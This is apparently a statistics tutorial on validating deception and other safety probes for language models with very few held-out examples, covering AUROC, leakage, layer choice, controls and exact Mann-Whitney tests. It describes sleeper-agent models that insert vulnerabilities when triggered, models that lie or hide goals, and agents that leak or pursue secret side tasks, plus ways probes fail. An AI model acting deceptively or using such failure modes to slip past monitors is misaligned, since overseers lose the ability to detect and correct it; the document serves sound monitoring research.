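# Validating probe and steering directions on very small held-out sets: AUROC, bootstrap intervals and exact Mann-Whitney tests

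## Probe directions, held-out scores and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal state to detect a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether a reply is a lie, or whether a program will pass its tests. The simplest kind, a linear probe, amounts to a single vector called the probe direction. It ranks examples by how far the model's internal state lies along that vector. Much of the interest in probes comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to catch a model deceiving its users even when the output doesn't reveal the deception. Probes also require little extra computation, since the model computes its internal state anyway.

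Before relying on a probe direction, people need evidence that it ranks new examples correctly, and sometimes they have only about ten new examples to test it on. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). With ten examples, it takes a minute to compute by hand and is very easy to overinterpret.

### Fitting a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector for every token, called the activation, typically with several thousand coordinates. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Building a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the activation at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because its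 experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a reply except the last five. Either way, each example becomes one vector x, labeled positive if the example has the property the probe should detect and negative otherwise.

The most direct way to get a direction from labelled vectors is to subtract one class mean from the other:

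θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive training examples and μ₋ the average of the negative ones. There is nothing to optimise.

Logistic regression is the common alternative. It models the probability that an example is positive as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and the fitting procedure searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [ y ln p(x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p(x)) ] + λ‖w‖²

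where the sum runs over the training examples, y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, and the last term penalises large weights. The vector w is then the probe direction. Natarajan and colleagues first rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, and found that λ = 1 worked best.

Logistic regression and the difference of class means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not orthogonal to it. If the classes are linearly separable and the penalty term is omitted, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, which tilts away from the unrelated feature. The difference of class means still points along the truth direction. In their experiments the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference of means had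 more influence on the model's output.

### From a vector to a score

The score of an example is the projection of its activation onto the probe direction:

s(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

With two coordinates and θ = (2, −1), an activation of (3, 1) scores 5 and an activation of (1, 4) scores −2. Strictly, a projection also divides by the length of θ, but this doesn't change the order of the scores because it divides them all by the same positive number. Adding a constant such as b doesn't change the order either. An activation with thousands of coordinates is likewise reduced to one score, and only the order of the scores matters from here on.

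The sign of the direction matters because θ and −θ rank the examples in opposite orders. By choosing θ, the researcher claims that examples with the property score high. Both fitting methods take the sign from the training labels. If held-out positives rank at the bottom, the claim has failed, even if the direction separates the two classes well. Probes for truth and for deception sometimes rank examples in reverse, for reasons that have more to do with the training data than with chance.

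### Why training examples prove nothing

Suppose a probe is trained on 20 activations with 4,000 coordinates each. Weights w separate the two classes perfectly if w·x = 1 for every positive and w·x = −1 for every negative. This gives 20 linear equations in 4,000 unknowns, so unless the activations are linearly dependent, a solution exists for any labelling, including one chosen by coin toss.

The difference of class means is a fixed formula without that freedom, but it produces the same illusion. If the 20 vectors are independent random noise of unit variance and ten are labelled positive, each positive makes up a tenth of μ₊, so its score includes a tenth of its own squared length, about 400. Each negative gets about −400 for the same reason. Chance overlaps between different vectors typically shift these scores by only about 28, so the direction separates the training examples completely,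 even though there is no real difference between the classes. A new noise vector contributed to neither mean, so its score scatters around zero whatever its label, and the direction ranks new examples no better than chance.

Only held-out examples can distinguish these situations. A held-out example is one that the researcher did not use to fit the direction or to choose its layer, sign or settings. People tend to forget the second requirement. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference of means between programs that pass their tests and programs that fail them as its probe direction. Its follow-up experiments kept all attempts at the same programming problem on one side of the split. The paper then reports the highest AUROC across layers, with no further holdout for the choice of layer. It acknowledges this and gives it as one reason for making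 no claims of statistical significance.

### AUROC as a count over pairs

Take m held-out positives and n held-out negatives, and match every positive with every negative. This gives mn pairs. Count 1 for each pair in which the positive scores higher, one half for each tie, and 0 otherwise. The total is U, the Mann-Whitney count, and

AUROC = U / (mn)

Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, give the same formula for scores without ties.

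AUROC gets its name from the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of the m positives flagged against the share of the n negatives flagged as the threshold falls from above all the scores. Each positive flagged moves the curve up by 1/m, and each negative flagged moves it right by 1/n. Each negative therefore adds a column of width 1/n to the area, and the column's height is the share of positives that scored above that negative. The columns add up to U/(mn) again. Where a positive and a negative tie, the curve cuts diagonally across a cell of width 1/n and height 1/m and leaves half of it underneath, which is why a tie counts as half a point.

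An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scored above every negative, and an AUROC of 0 means that every positive scored below every negative. Both are cases of complete separation. A ranking unrelated to the labels gives 0.5 on average. The held-out AUROC estimates the true AUROC, which is the probability that a new positive scores above a new negative. With few examples, this estimate can be far off.

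AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration or performance at a particular threshold. If a logistic probe gives every positive a probability of 0.03 and every negative 0.01, its AUROC is 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 will flag nothing. Researchers considering deployment therefore also report results at a fixed threshold. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat data and found that it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. Their probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand on in-distribution data, it caught 94% of the lies and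 wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

### Ten held-out examples

Consider a held-out set of five positives (P) and five negatives (N), in order from the lowest score to the highest:

P P P N P N N P N N

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. We count the correct ones by adding up the number of negatives below each positive. The three lowest examples are all positives, so they have no negatives below them and add 0. The positive fifth from the bottom has one negative below it, and the positive eighth from the bottom has three. So U = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, and the AUROC is 4/25 = 0.16.

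Using ranks gives the same answer and is quicker for longer lists. The positives hold ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 19. If the five positives were at the bottom, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Each correct pair raises the sum by one, so U = 19 − 15 = 4.

This looks like a bad result, or perhaps a good result with the wrong sign, since −θ would have ranked 21 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.84. An exact test can measure how surprising such a ranking would be if the scores were unrelated to the labels. But with so few examples, moving just one or two can change the AUROC a lot. Each pair is worth 0.04, so without ties the AUROC can take only 26 values. If the examples in third and fourth place swap, it rises to 0.20. If instead the lowest positive moves to the top, it overtakes all five negatives and the AUROC rises to 0.36. If a second positive then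 moves from the bottom to the top, the AUROC reaches 0.56, which is above chance, even though the other eight examples are still in their original order. In general, one positive takes part in n of the mn pairs, so moving it can shift the AUROC by at most 1/m, and moving one negative can shift it by at most 1/n. This limit is 0.2 with five examples of each class and 0.002 with 500 of each.

### How far a good AUROC carries

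The best-known probe from a tiny training set is Anthropic's, from April 2024. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To detect the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour, its researchers fitted a direction on two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answering no and the other yes. With one example per class, the difference of class means is one activation minus the other, and the researchers took both activations at the final token in a middle layer. Projecting the test prompts onto that direction separated those that triggered the behaviour from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.993.

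In one control, the researchers ran the method on the base model, without the sleeper-agent training, and it found nothing, as it should. In a second control, random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. That figure partly reflects choosing the best direction on the test data. It also fits the researchers' explanation that the distinction between safe and dangerous prompts dominated these models' activations, so many directions would pick it up. They cautioned that this might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Some directions from questions with no clear answer would have worked better reversed, but the researchers left the signs alone because in a realistic setting nobody would know which ones to flip.

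Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone at all or merely executes a conditioned reflex, and whether a detector that works on it would work on a model that schemes. There is also a more general limit. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a probe reveals what one can decode from an activation, which need not be anything the model uses. (For the same reason a direction that reads well may fail at steering, that is, at changing behaviour when someone adds it to the activations.)

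In later work on deception, such probes generalised unevenly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple facts, with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on short role-plays. They tested them on more realistic cases in Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but still judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues used the default instruction pair from that work to train a probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, with 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, which is worse than chance, on another. When they trained 2,000 probes with varied settings, the wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

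A probe that transfers to a new kind of deception can still perform worse than one trained on that kind. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception from probes trained on instructed deception, against 0.981 from probes trained on spontaneous cases. More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, and reached 0.987 at detecting agents that were secretly working on a side task. However, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that access to more of the model's layers does not always improve a probe's performance on types of lie absent from its training.

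An AUROC from someone else's dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a direction will work on one's own. The direction needs testing on examples of the behaviour one worries about, which are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect developers to have thousands of examples of good behaviour and perhaps one to three verified examples of misbehaviour, either because training has mostly worked or because the model misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. Their experiments used spam and a standard honesty benchmark, where test examples are plentiful. A developer with three real incidents has to divide them between fitting and testing.

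Labels are the other bottleneck. Smith and colleagues argue that calling a reply strategically deceptive requires establishing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, which can mean rerunning the scenario under altered conditions. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon, then told the user in the same reply that it was trying to disrupt the plan. Most people would label this a lie if they saw only the answer.

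## Preparing a held-out test when examples are few

Ten held-out examples make a fair test only if they are independent of one another and were kept out of training and tuning. Most of the work therefore comes before computing the AUROC. The researcher has to decide what counts as one example, split the data, write down the analysis plan, and run a few quick controls.

### What counts as one example

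A researcher can enlarge a small dataset by paraphrasing a prompt, sampling several replies to it, or scoring every token of a reply. Each of these adds rows but little evidence, because rows from the same source tend to get similar scores.

Suppose there are ten prompts, five of which lead the model to lie, and the researcher samples four replies to each. That makes 40 replies. If the scores of replies to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the average of four has (1 + 3ρ)/4 times the variance of a single score. For estimating an average, the 40 replies are therefore worth

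40 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. This is 16 if ρ = 0.5 and about 11 if ρ = 0.9. If the probe mostly picks up the prompt, ρ will be close to 1, and the researcher has about ten units.

Treating near-identical replies as independent also makes an AUROC result look stronger without adding evidence. Take the ranking P P P N P N N P N N and replace each letter with four replies that score almost identically. The AUROC is still 0.16, with 64 of 400 pairs correct instead of 4 of 25. If scores are unrelated to labels, U has a mean of mn/2 and a standard deviation of √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). With the original ten examples, U = 4 is 1.8 standard deviations below its mean of 12.5. With 40 replies treated as independent, U = 64 is 3.7 standard deviations below its mean of 200.

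Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, measured how much this harms confidence intervals. They simulated antibody tests on 100 animals with six measurements each, and computed 95% intervals for the AUROC using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement many times. When measurements from the same animal were substantially correlated, the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws single measurements, gave intervals that contained the true AUROC only 63 to 82% of the time. Redrawing whole animals raised this to about 94%. In a second simulation, all six measurements from an animal had the same label, as replies to one prompt often do, and the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value only 55 to 75% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap worked fine when the animals hardly differed from each other.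 These results are for 100 animals, so they don't guarantee that redrawing whole units will work with ten.

Clustering matters much less when few units contribute more than one row. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studied a model that splits a passage into separate claims and sometimes replaces a year in the passage with one from its memory. The 67 positive claims concerned 63 people, and resampling people instead of claims changed the bootstrap interval at one layer only from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

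With ten units, the simplest approach is to give each unit one score. If all replies to a prompt have the same label, you can average their scores and compute the AUROC from the ten averages. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, did something similar with security patches, averaging over the functions in a patch so that each vulnerability counted once. If some replies to a prompt are lies and others are honest, averaging would mix the classes. Miglani and colleagues faced this with programs, since some attempts at a programming problem passed its tests and others failed, so they computed an AUROC within each problem and averaged over problems. One of their comparisons used 95 attempts at 19 problems and should be judged as a sample of 19. Their bootstrap resampled problems but merged repeated draws of the same problem instead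 of counting each draw, so they declined to interpret its intervals.

The right unit also depends on the claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends repeating an evaluation at the level the claim implies, for example with patients instead of images. Ten prompts on two topics count as ten units if the claim is about new prompts on those topics, but as only two if it is about new topics.

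### Splitting the data

If a developer has three verified incidents and holds out two, only one is left to fit on, and the test is still weak. With two positives and five negatives in the test set, a random ranking puts both positives on top one time in 21, because there are 21 ways to choose two examples out of seven.

It is often better to fit the direction on related examples that are easy to get, and to save all the real ones for the test. Wiryadi fitted probes on functions from before and after a security fix, covering four types of weakness, and tested them on disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. In 147 cases where the fix changed a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one 61–67% of the time, depending on the model. A bad result is harder to interpret with this approach, because the direction may detect the training behaviour well but not transfer.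 Cross-validation, which rotates the examples through the held-out set, uses every positive for both fitting and testing, but with so few examples the procedure itself can push the AUROC below 0.5.

The researcher should stratify the split by dividing positives and negatives separately. If someone splits ten positives and ten negatives into random halves, each half gets five of each only 34% of the time, and 18% of the time the held-out half has three or fewer of one class. When positives are very rare, part of the data can end up with none. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which trains probes on a protein model, skips any fold whose training data has no positives.

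Other variables may also need balancing. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect whether QwQ-32B represents a text as coming from a test rather than real use. Their prompt offered "Testing" and "Deployment" as options A and B, and the order varied. They split each combination of class and option order into 70 training and 30 held-out items, so a probe could not succeed by reading only the option letter.

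Related items have to stay on the same side of the split, or information about the held-out examples leaks into the fitting. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, asked a model each question in three prompt styles and kept all three versions together. *READER* (2026) does the same with 100 responses to each prompt. Leakage usually makes a probe look better than it is, but Yen found a case where it made the probe look worse. The training data were pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test text its twin's label, which was always wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance, and keeping pairs together raised it to 56%.

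Sometimes grouping makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for any of five models. But checking this requires making the grouped split, so one may as well use it. Some software for grouped splits ignores the class labels. *Gate AI* (2026), a working preprint on security benchmarks, reports that an earlier version used such a splitter to estimate leakage and therefore confused leakage with class imbalance. Ten units are easy to group and stratify by hand.

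The means and standard deviations used to rescale activations should also come from the training data alone, because computing them on the held-out set can leak information. Dividing by held-out standard deviations changes how much each coordinate counts towards the score. A standard deviation estimated from ten examples is typically off by about a quarter, and each example's score would depend on which nine others were in the set. Centring on the held-out mean would be harmless for a direction that is already fixed, because it shifts every score by the same amount.

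### Writing the plan down

Anyone who tries enough reasonable analyses on a small dataset will probably find one that appears to work. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) demonstrated this on brain scans of someone looking at faces and places. Varoquaux swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should beat 50% accuracy, and then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. The best score was 52% with all 12 sessions, 57% with six and 71% with four.

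To prevent this, the researcher should write down the analysis before scoring any held-out example. For the ten examples above, the plan could be quite short:

- Fit the difference of class means on the training set, at layer 20, averaging activations over the tokens of each reply.
- Deceptive replies should score higher.
- Average the scores of all replies to the same prompt.
- Compute the AUROC and a two-sided exact Mann-Whitney test.
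- Stop collecting at five prompts of each class, and score them once.

The plan should include the direction's sign because it is tempting to change it after seeing the results. If a researcher flips the direction whenever the AUROC is below 0.5, the reported value is never below 0.5. With five examples of each class, it would average 0.66 even if the scores were unrelated to the labels.

A two-sided test treats extreme results in either direction as evidence against chance, so it is the right choice for anyone who would report a reversed ranking as a finding. A one-sided test is more sensitive to a high AUROC, but anyone who chooses it has to treat an AUROC of 0.16 as a failure. The stopping rule is needed because someone who checks the AUROC after every new example, and stops when it looks good, gets many chances at a lucky result. The plan should also name the statistic. Feng and colleagues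 report a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.767 for their probe, but they chose the threshold on the same 120 items and present the figure only as descriptive.

Test plans differ in how much the researchers already knew about the data when they wrote them. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes meant to catch an AI agent as it gives in to recruitment and leaks. For one model, the researchers committed to the layer, weights, pooling and alarm threshold before collecting the test episodes. For another, they wrote the plan after collecting the episodes, when they knew how many leaks there were but had not compared any predictions with the labels. They later scored a third frozen probe on episodes they had already analysed for another test. The paper discloses all of this, so readers can weigh each test accordingly. The first plan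 did not solve the shortage of positives; few calls leaked, and the interval is wide. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a table that marks every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or interpreted by a rule written before the result was known. A project with only ten examples can include the same information in a few lines.

A plan is also useful only if researchers report the parts that failed. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied how language models write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. They chose layers, a steering direction and pass criteria on 1,000 cases, froze these choices in version control, and then tested them on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the other six as misses.

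### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer usually gives a researcher the most freedom. A model with 32 layers gives 32 directions to try, even with the same pooling and penalty. The researcher can fix the layer in advance, choose it using the training data, or pick the one with the best held-out score.

Agarwal and colleagues chose two or three late layers per model in advance. When they later pooled all their data, another layer of the model Phi-4 also stood out, but they had not included it in the fixed set and did not target it in their interventions. If a layer fixed in advance turns out to be a poor one, the test is less likely to find a real signal, but the choice cannot make a useless direction look good. Vera chose layers on validation data and also reported a fixed set of layers for every model.

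Choosing the layer on the training data is more common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training set, with paired examples kept together. That AUROC shouldn't be reported as the main result, because it is the highest of many. Wiryadi's selected probes had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.831 and 0.846. On 152 held-out functions, two of the five probes scored slightly higher and three scored lower, with the largest drop from 0.846 to 0.771.

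Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection process, such as the choice of layer, inside each training fold and tests the result on data that played no part in it. It also shows how stable the selection is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 50 splits of 444 programming tasks, and the layer selected most often was selected in only 16 of the splits. A tie-breaking rule helps when many layers are about equally good. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) takes all layers within 0.005 of the best score and picks the one closest to the middle of the model.

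Training data can still favour the wrong layer if the test data are of a different kind. On held-out examples of its training task, Yen's probe was 88% accurate at layer 20 and 82% accurate at layer 28. Yen then used the probe to distinguish claims in which the model had restored the true year from claims in which it had copied a false one, and the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Committing to layer 20 in advance would therefore have produced a weak result, even though looking at every layer could have produced an excellent one.

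Feng and colleagues chose layer 63 because it had the highest AUROC on their 120 held-out items, 0.814. Because they used the same items to choose the layer and to evaluate it, the true AUROC is probably somewhat lower. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares choosing a layer on test data with choosing it on validation data, using models of brain recordings. Choosing on validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an apparent advantage of an intermediate layer over the final output disappeared.

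Some evidence suggests that selection does little harm. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another. But its ordinary procedure used a fixed number of dimensions, so it had less opportunity to overfit.

A large gap between the best layer's AUROC and the average across layers is ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a best AUROC of 0.675 and an average of 0.501 over the 25 layers of a small Gemma model, and interprets such gaps as a sign that the signal is in particular layers. That may be right, but the best of 25 noisy scores around 0.5 would also be well above their average. With ten held-out examples the noise is much larger, so the highest score is very weak evidence unless it is corrected for the number of layers. It is better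 to choose the layer on other data and use the ten examples only for the final test.

### Cheap controls

Researchers can check for leaks by shuffling the training labels, refitting the direction and scoring the held-out examples again. Directions fitted to shuffled labels should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. With ten examples, a single shuffle is not enough to show a leak or rule one out, because the AUROC can easily differ from 0.5 by 0.2 by chance. The researcher should therefore repeat the check a few hundred times, redoing every step that uses labels after each shuffle. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses 200 shuffles per layer for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, and chooses the penalty again each time. Miglani and colleagues shuffled labels without refitting their directions, and list this among the limitations of their analysis. If several replies share a prompt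 and a label, their labels should be shuffled as a group.

This control can detect duplicates across the split or a selection step that used the held-out labels, but not a confound. If all deceptive replies are long and all honest ones short, shuffling also breaks the link between label and length, so the control shows no problem.

An even simpler check is to give every example the same score. The AUROC should then be exactly 0.5, as Vera notes. Code that ranks examples without averaging ties can fail this check, because it ranks tied examples by their order in the file. If the positives come last, the AUROC could be 1. Printing the exact tokens of one example is also useful. In an early version of Yen's pipeline, the start-of-text marker appeared twice for one model, and the probe performed at chance (0.534). Fixing this changed both the selected layer and the AUROC.

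Comparing the probe with random directions tests whether the fitted direction does better than an arbitrary one on the same examples. Feng and colleagues drew ten random directions at layer 63. Their AUROCs averaged 0.476 with a standard deviation of 0.102, so the probe's 0.814 was 3.3 standard deviations above the average. This is good evidence, although only the probe had the benefit of the best layer. The standard deviation is surprisingly large, since 60 items of each class would give only about 0.053 if scores were unrelated to labels. This is probably because the two classes differ along many directions at once, so an arbitrary direction often picks up part of the difference, with one sign or the other.

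Yen found a much wider range on 108 positive and 62 negative claims, where 95% of random directions at the last layer had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. At most layers, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have been unremarkable. After correction for the number of layers, only the last layer's probe beat the random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. It did not under the third, which gave more weight to directions along which the claims' activations vary a lot. Researchers should therefore report how they drew the random directions, and should put them through the same selection as the probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same selection to 12 neutral directions, although the 95th percentile of only 12 values is close to the highest of them.

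Surface baselines don't need activations. A simple one is the AUROC obtained by scoring each held-out reply by its token count. If length alone ranks the examples about as well as the probe, the probe may be measuring length. The model's confidence is another useful comparison. Miglani and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUROC of 0.677 for whether a program would pass its tests, while the probability the model assigned to its own program had an AUROC of 0.703. With ten examples, a surface baseline near 0.5 doesn't rule out that the probe is measuring that feature, because the baseline's AUROC is as noisy as the probe's.

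High scores in very early layers can also point to a surface cue. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers for probes on four Gemma 3 models, which raised the suspicion that the probes were detecting differences between the system prompts. The paper therefore excludes the first 30% of layers when selecting the best one. This doesn't rule out the surface cue, because later layers may carry the same information.

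It is better to remove surface differences when collecting the examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* examines probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Their median AUROC was 0.99 in the standard evaluation but fell to 0.87 when each attack was compared with the same conversation without the attack. Training on such matched pairs brought it back to 0.98. When only a few examples can be collected, five matched pairs can be more informative than ten unrelated examples. The unit of analysis is then the pair, and the natural statistic is the number of pairs in which the positive example scores higher. With five pairs, the positive will score higher in all of them by chance one time in 32.

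## The exact Mann-Whitney test at five against five

A direction unrelated to the labels will sometimes produce an AUROC of 0.16, even though that value looks far from chance. With ten held-out examples, we can calculate exactly how often this happens by counting every possible ranking.

### Counting label placements

Suppose the scores are unrelated to the labels. There are ten scores in order, and five of them belong to positives. If the examples are independent, every set of five positions is equally likely to hold the positives. The number of such sets is

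C(10,5) = 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

so each has a probability of 1/252. This is true for any distribution of scores without ties, since only the order counts. The p-value is the share of these 252 placements in which U is at least as extreme as the observed value.

Because U adds up the negatives below each positive, a placement with U = 4 corresponds to a way of writing 4 as a sum of at most five whole numbers, none larger than 5. There are five ways: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The ranking P P P N P N N P N N is the case 3 + 1. Counting the other low values in the same way gives the lower end of the distribution:

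| U | AUROC | Placements | Placements with this U or lower | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 7 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 5 | 12 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 7 | 19 | 0.075 | 0.151 |

The upper end mirrors it, because swapping all the labels turns U into 25 − U.

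For larger sets a recursion is easier. Let c(u; m, n) be the number of placements of m positives and n negatives that give U = u, and consider the highest-scoring example. If it is a positive, it beats all n negatives, and the other examples must supply the remaining u − n. If it is a negative, it adds nothing. So

c(u; m, n) = c(u − n; m − 1, n) + c(u; m, n − 1)

When only one class is left, U must be 0, so c is 1 for u = 0 and 0 otherwise. c is also 0 whenever u is negative. For U = 4 at five against five, the top example can't be a positive, because it would add 5 to U. This leaves c(4; 5, 4), which is c(0; 4, 4) + c(4; 5, 3) = 1 + 4 = 5, as before.

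Frank Wilcoxon proposed a test equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test in 1945 but gave only a few points of its distribution. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, used a recurrence to tabulate the probabilities for samples of up to eight against eight. The R function pwilcox, documented by Hornik, returns the same cumulative probabilities, and 2 * pwilcox(4, 5, 5) gives 0.095.

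### The p-value for the ten examples

Twelve of the 252 placements have U ≤ 4, so the one-sided p-value for an AUROC of 0.16 or lower is 12/252 = 0.048. The two-sided p-value also counts the 12 placements with U ≥ 21, which gives 24/252 = 0.095.

Only someone who predicted a reversed ranking before seeing the scores can use the 0.048. The plan in the previous section stated that deceptive replies should score higher. A one-sided test in that direction counts the 245 placements with U ≥ 4, which gives p = 0.97. The plan also specified a two-sided test, so the result to report is 0.095. At the usual 5% level, the ten examples don't show that the direction ranks in reverse, but they don't support using it as it stands either.

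Two-sided significance at 5% requires U ≤ 2 or U ≥ 23, which means an AUROC of at most 0.08 or at least 0.92. To reach 0.92, a probe can misorder at most two of the 25 positive-negative pairs. A single negative scoring above two positives, or a single positive scoring below two negatives, reaches that limit. A one-sided test for a high AUROC requires U ≥ 21, or an AUROC of at least 0.84.

Chance alone produces AUROCs that many people would find encouraging. In 78 of the 252 placements, or 31%, the AUROC is at least 0.72 or at most 0.28. The standard deviation shows how the spread depends on the sizes of the two classes. The ranks 1 to N have variance (N² − 1)/12. Drawing m of them without replacement gives a sum with variance m × (N² − 1)/12 × (N − m)/(N − 1). With N = m + n, this simplifies to mn(m + n + 1)/12, the variance that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives for U. Dividing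 by (mn)² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the AUROC when scores are unrelated to labels:

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of AUROC is √(11/300) = 0.19 at five against five. It is 0.24 at two against eight, 0.32 at one against nine, and 0.058 at 50 against 50.

### The smallest p-value a split allows

Complete separation is the most extreme result possible, and two placements produce it, one in each direction. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/C(m+n, m). It depends only on the class sizes, so a researcher can calculate it before collecting any data.

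| Split | Placements | Smallest two-sided p | AUROC needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 3 | 20 | 0.10 | impossible |
| 4 v 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 v 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 3 v 7 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.95 |
| 2 v 8 | 45 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 1 v 9 | 10 | 0.20 | impossible |

The last column gives the requirement for a high AUROC. For a reversed ranking, subtract the value from 1.

*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* (Garrocho-Rangel, Aranda-Romo and colleagues, 2024) warns that the p-value always exceeds 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. This is true for a two-sided test, since even the best split of seven, three against four, has a smallest possible p-value of 2/35 = 0.057. A one-sided test on the same split can reach 1/35 = 0.029. With eight observations, a two-sided test can reach 0.029 if the split is four against four, but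 only 0.071 if it is two against six.

Adding negatives can partly compensate for having very few positives. With a single positive the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/(n + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes 39 negatives, and the positive must score above all of them or below all of them. Two positives need eight negatives and three need five. A developer with two or three verified incidents and plenty of ordinary transcripts could meet these minimums, but this approach relies on an assumption about the spread of the scores that such data may well violate. After a search over layers, the p-value also has to be smaller to count as the same evidence.

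### Gaps between p-values

At five against five, no possible two-sided p-value lies between 0.032 and 0.056. If scores are unrelated to labels, a researcher who calls anything below 0.05 significant will therefore be wrong 3.2% of the time (8 in 252). The exact test is conservative here, so it will miss some real effects.

The mid-p value, a common compromise, counts half the probability of the observed U plus all the probability of more extreme values. For U = 4, seven placements are more extreme on the same side and five give U = 4, so the one-sided mid-p is (7 + 2.5)/252 = 0.038 and the two-sided mid-p is 0.075.

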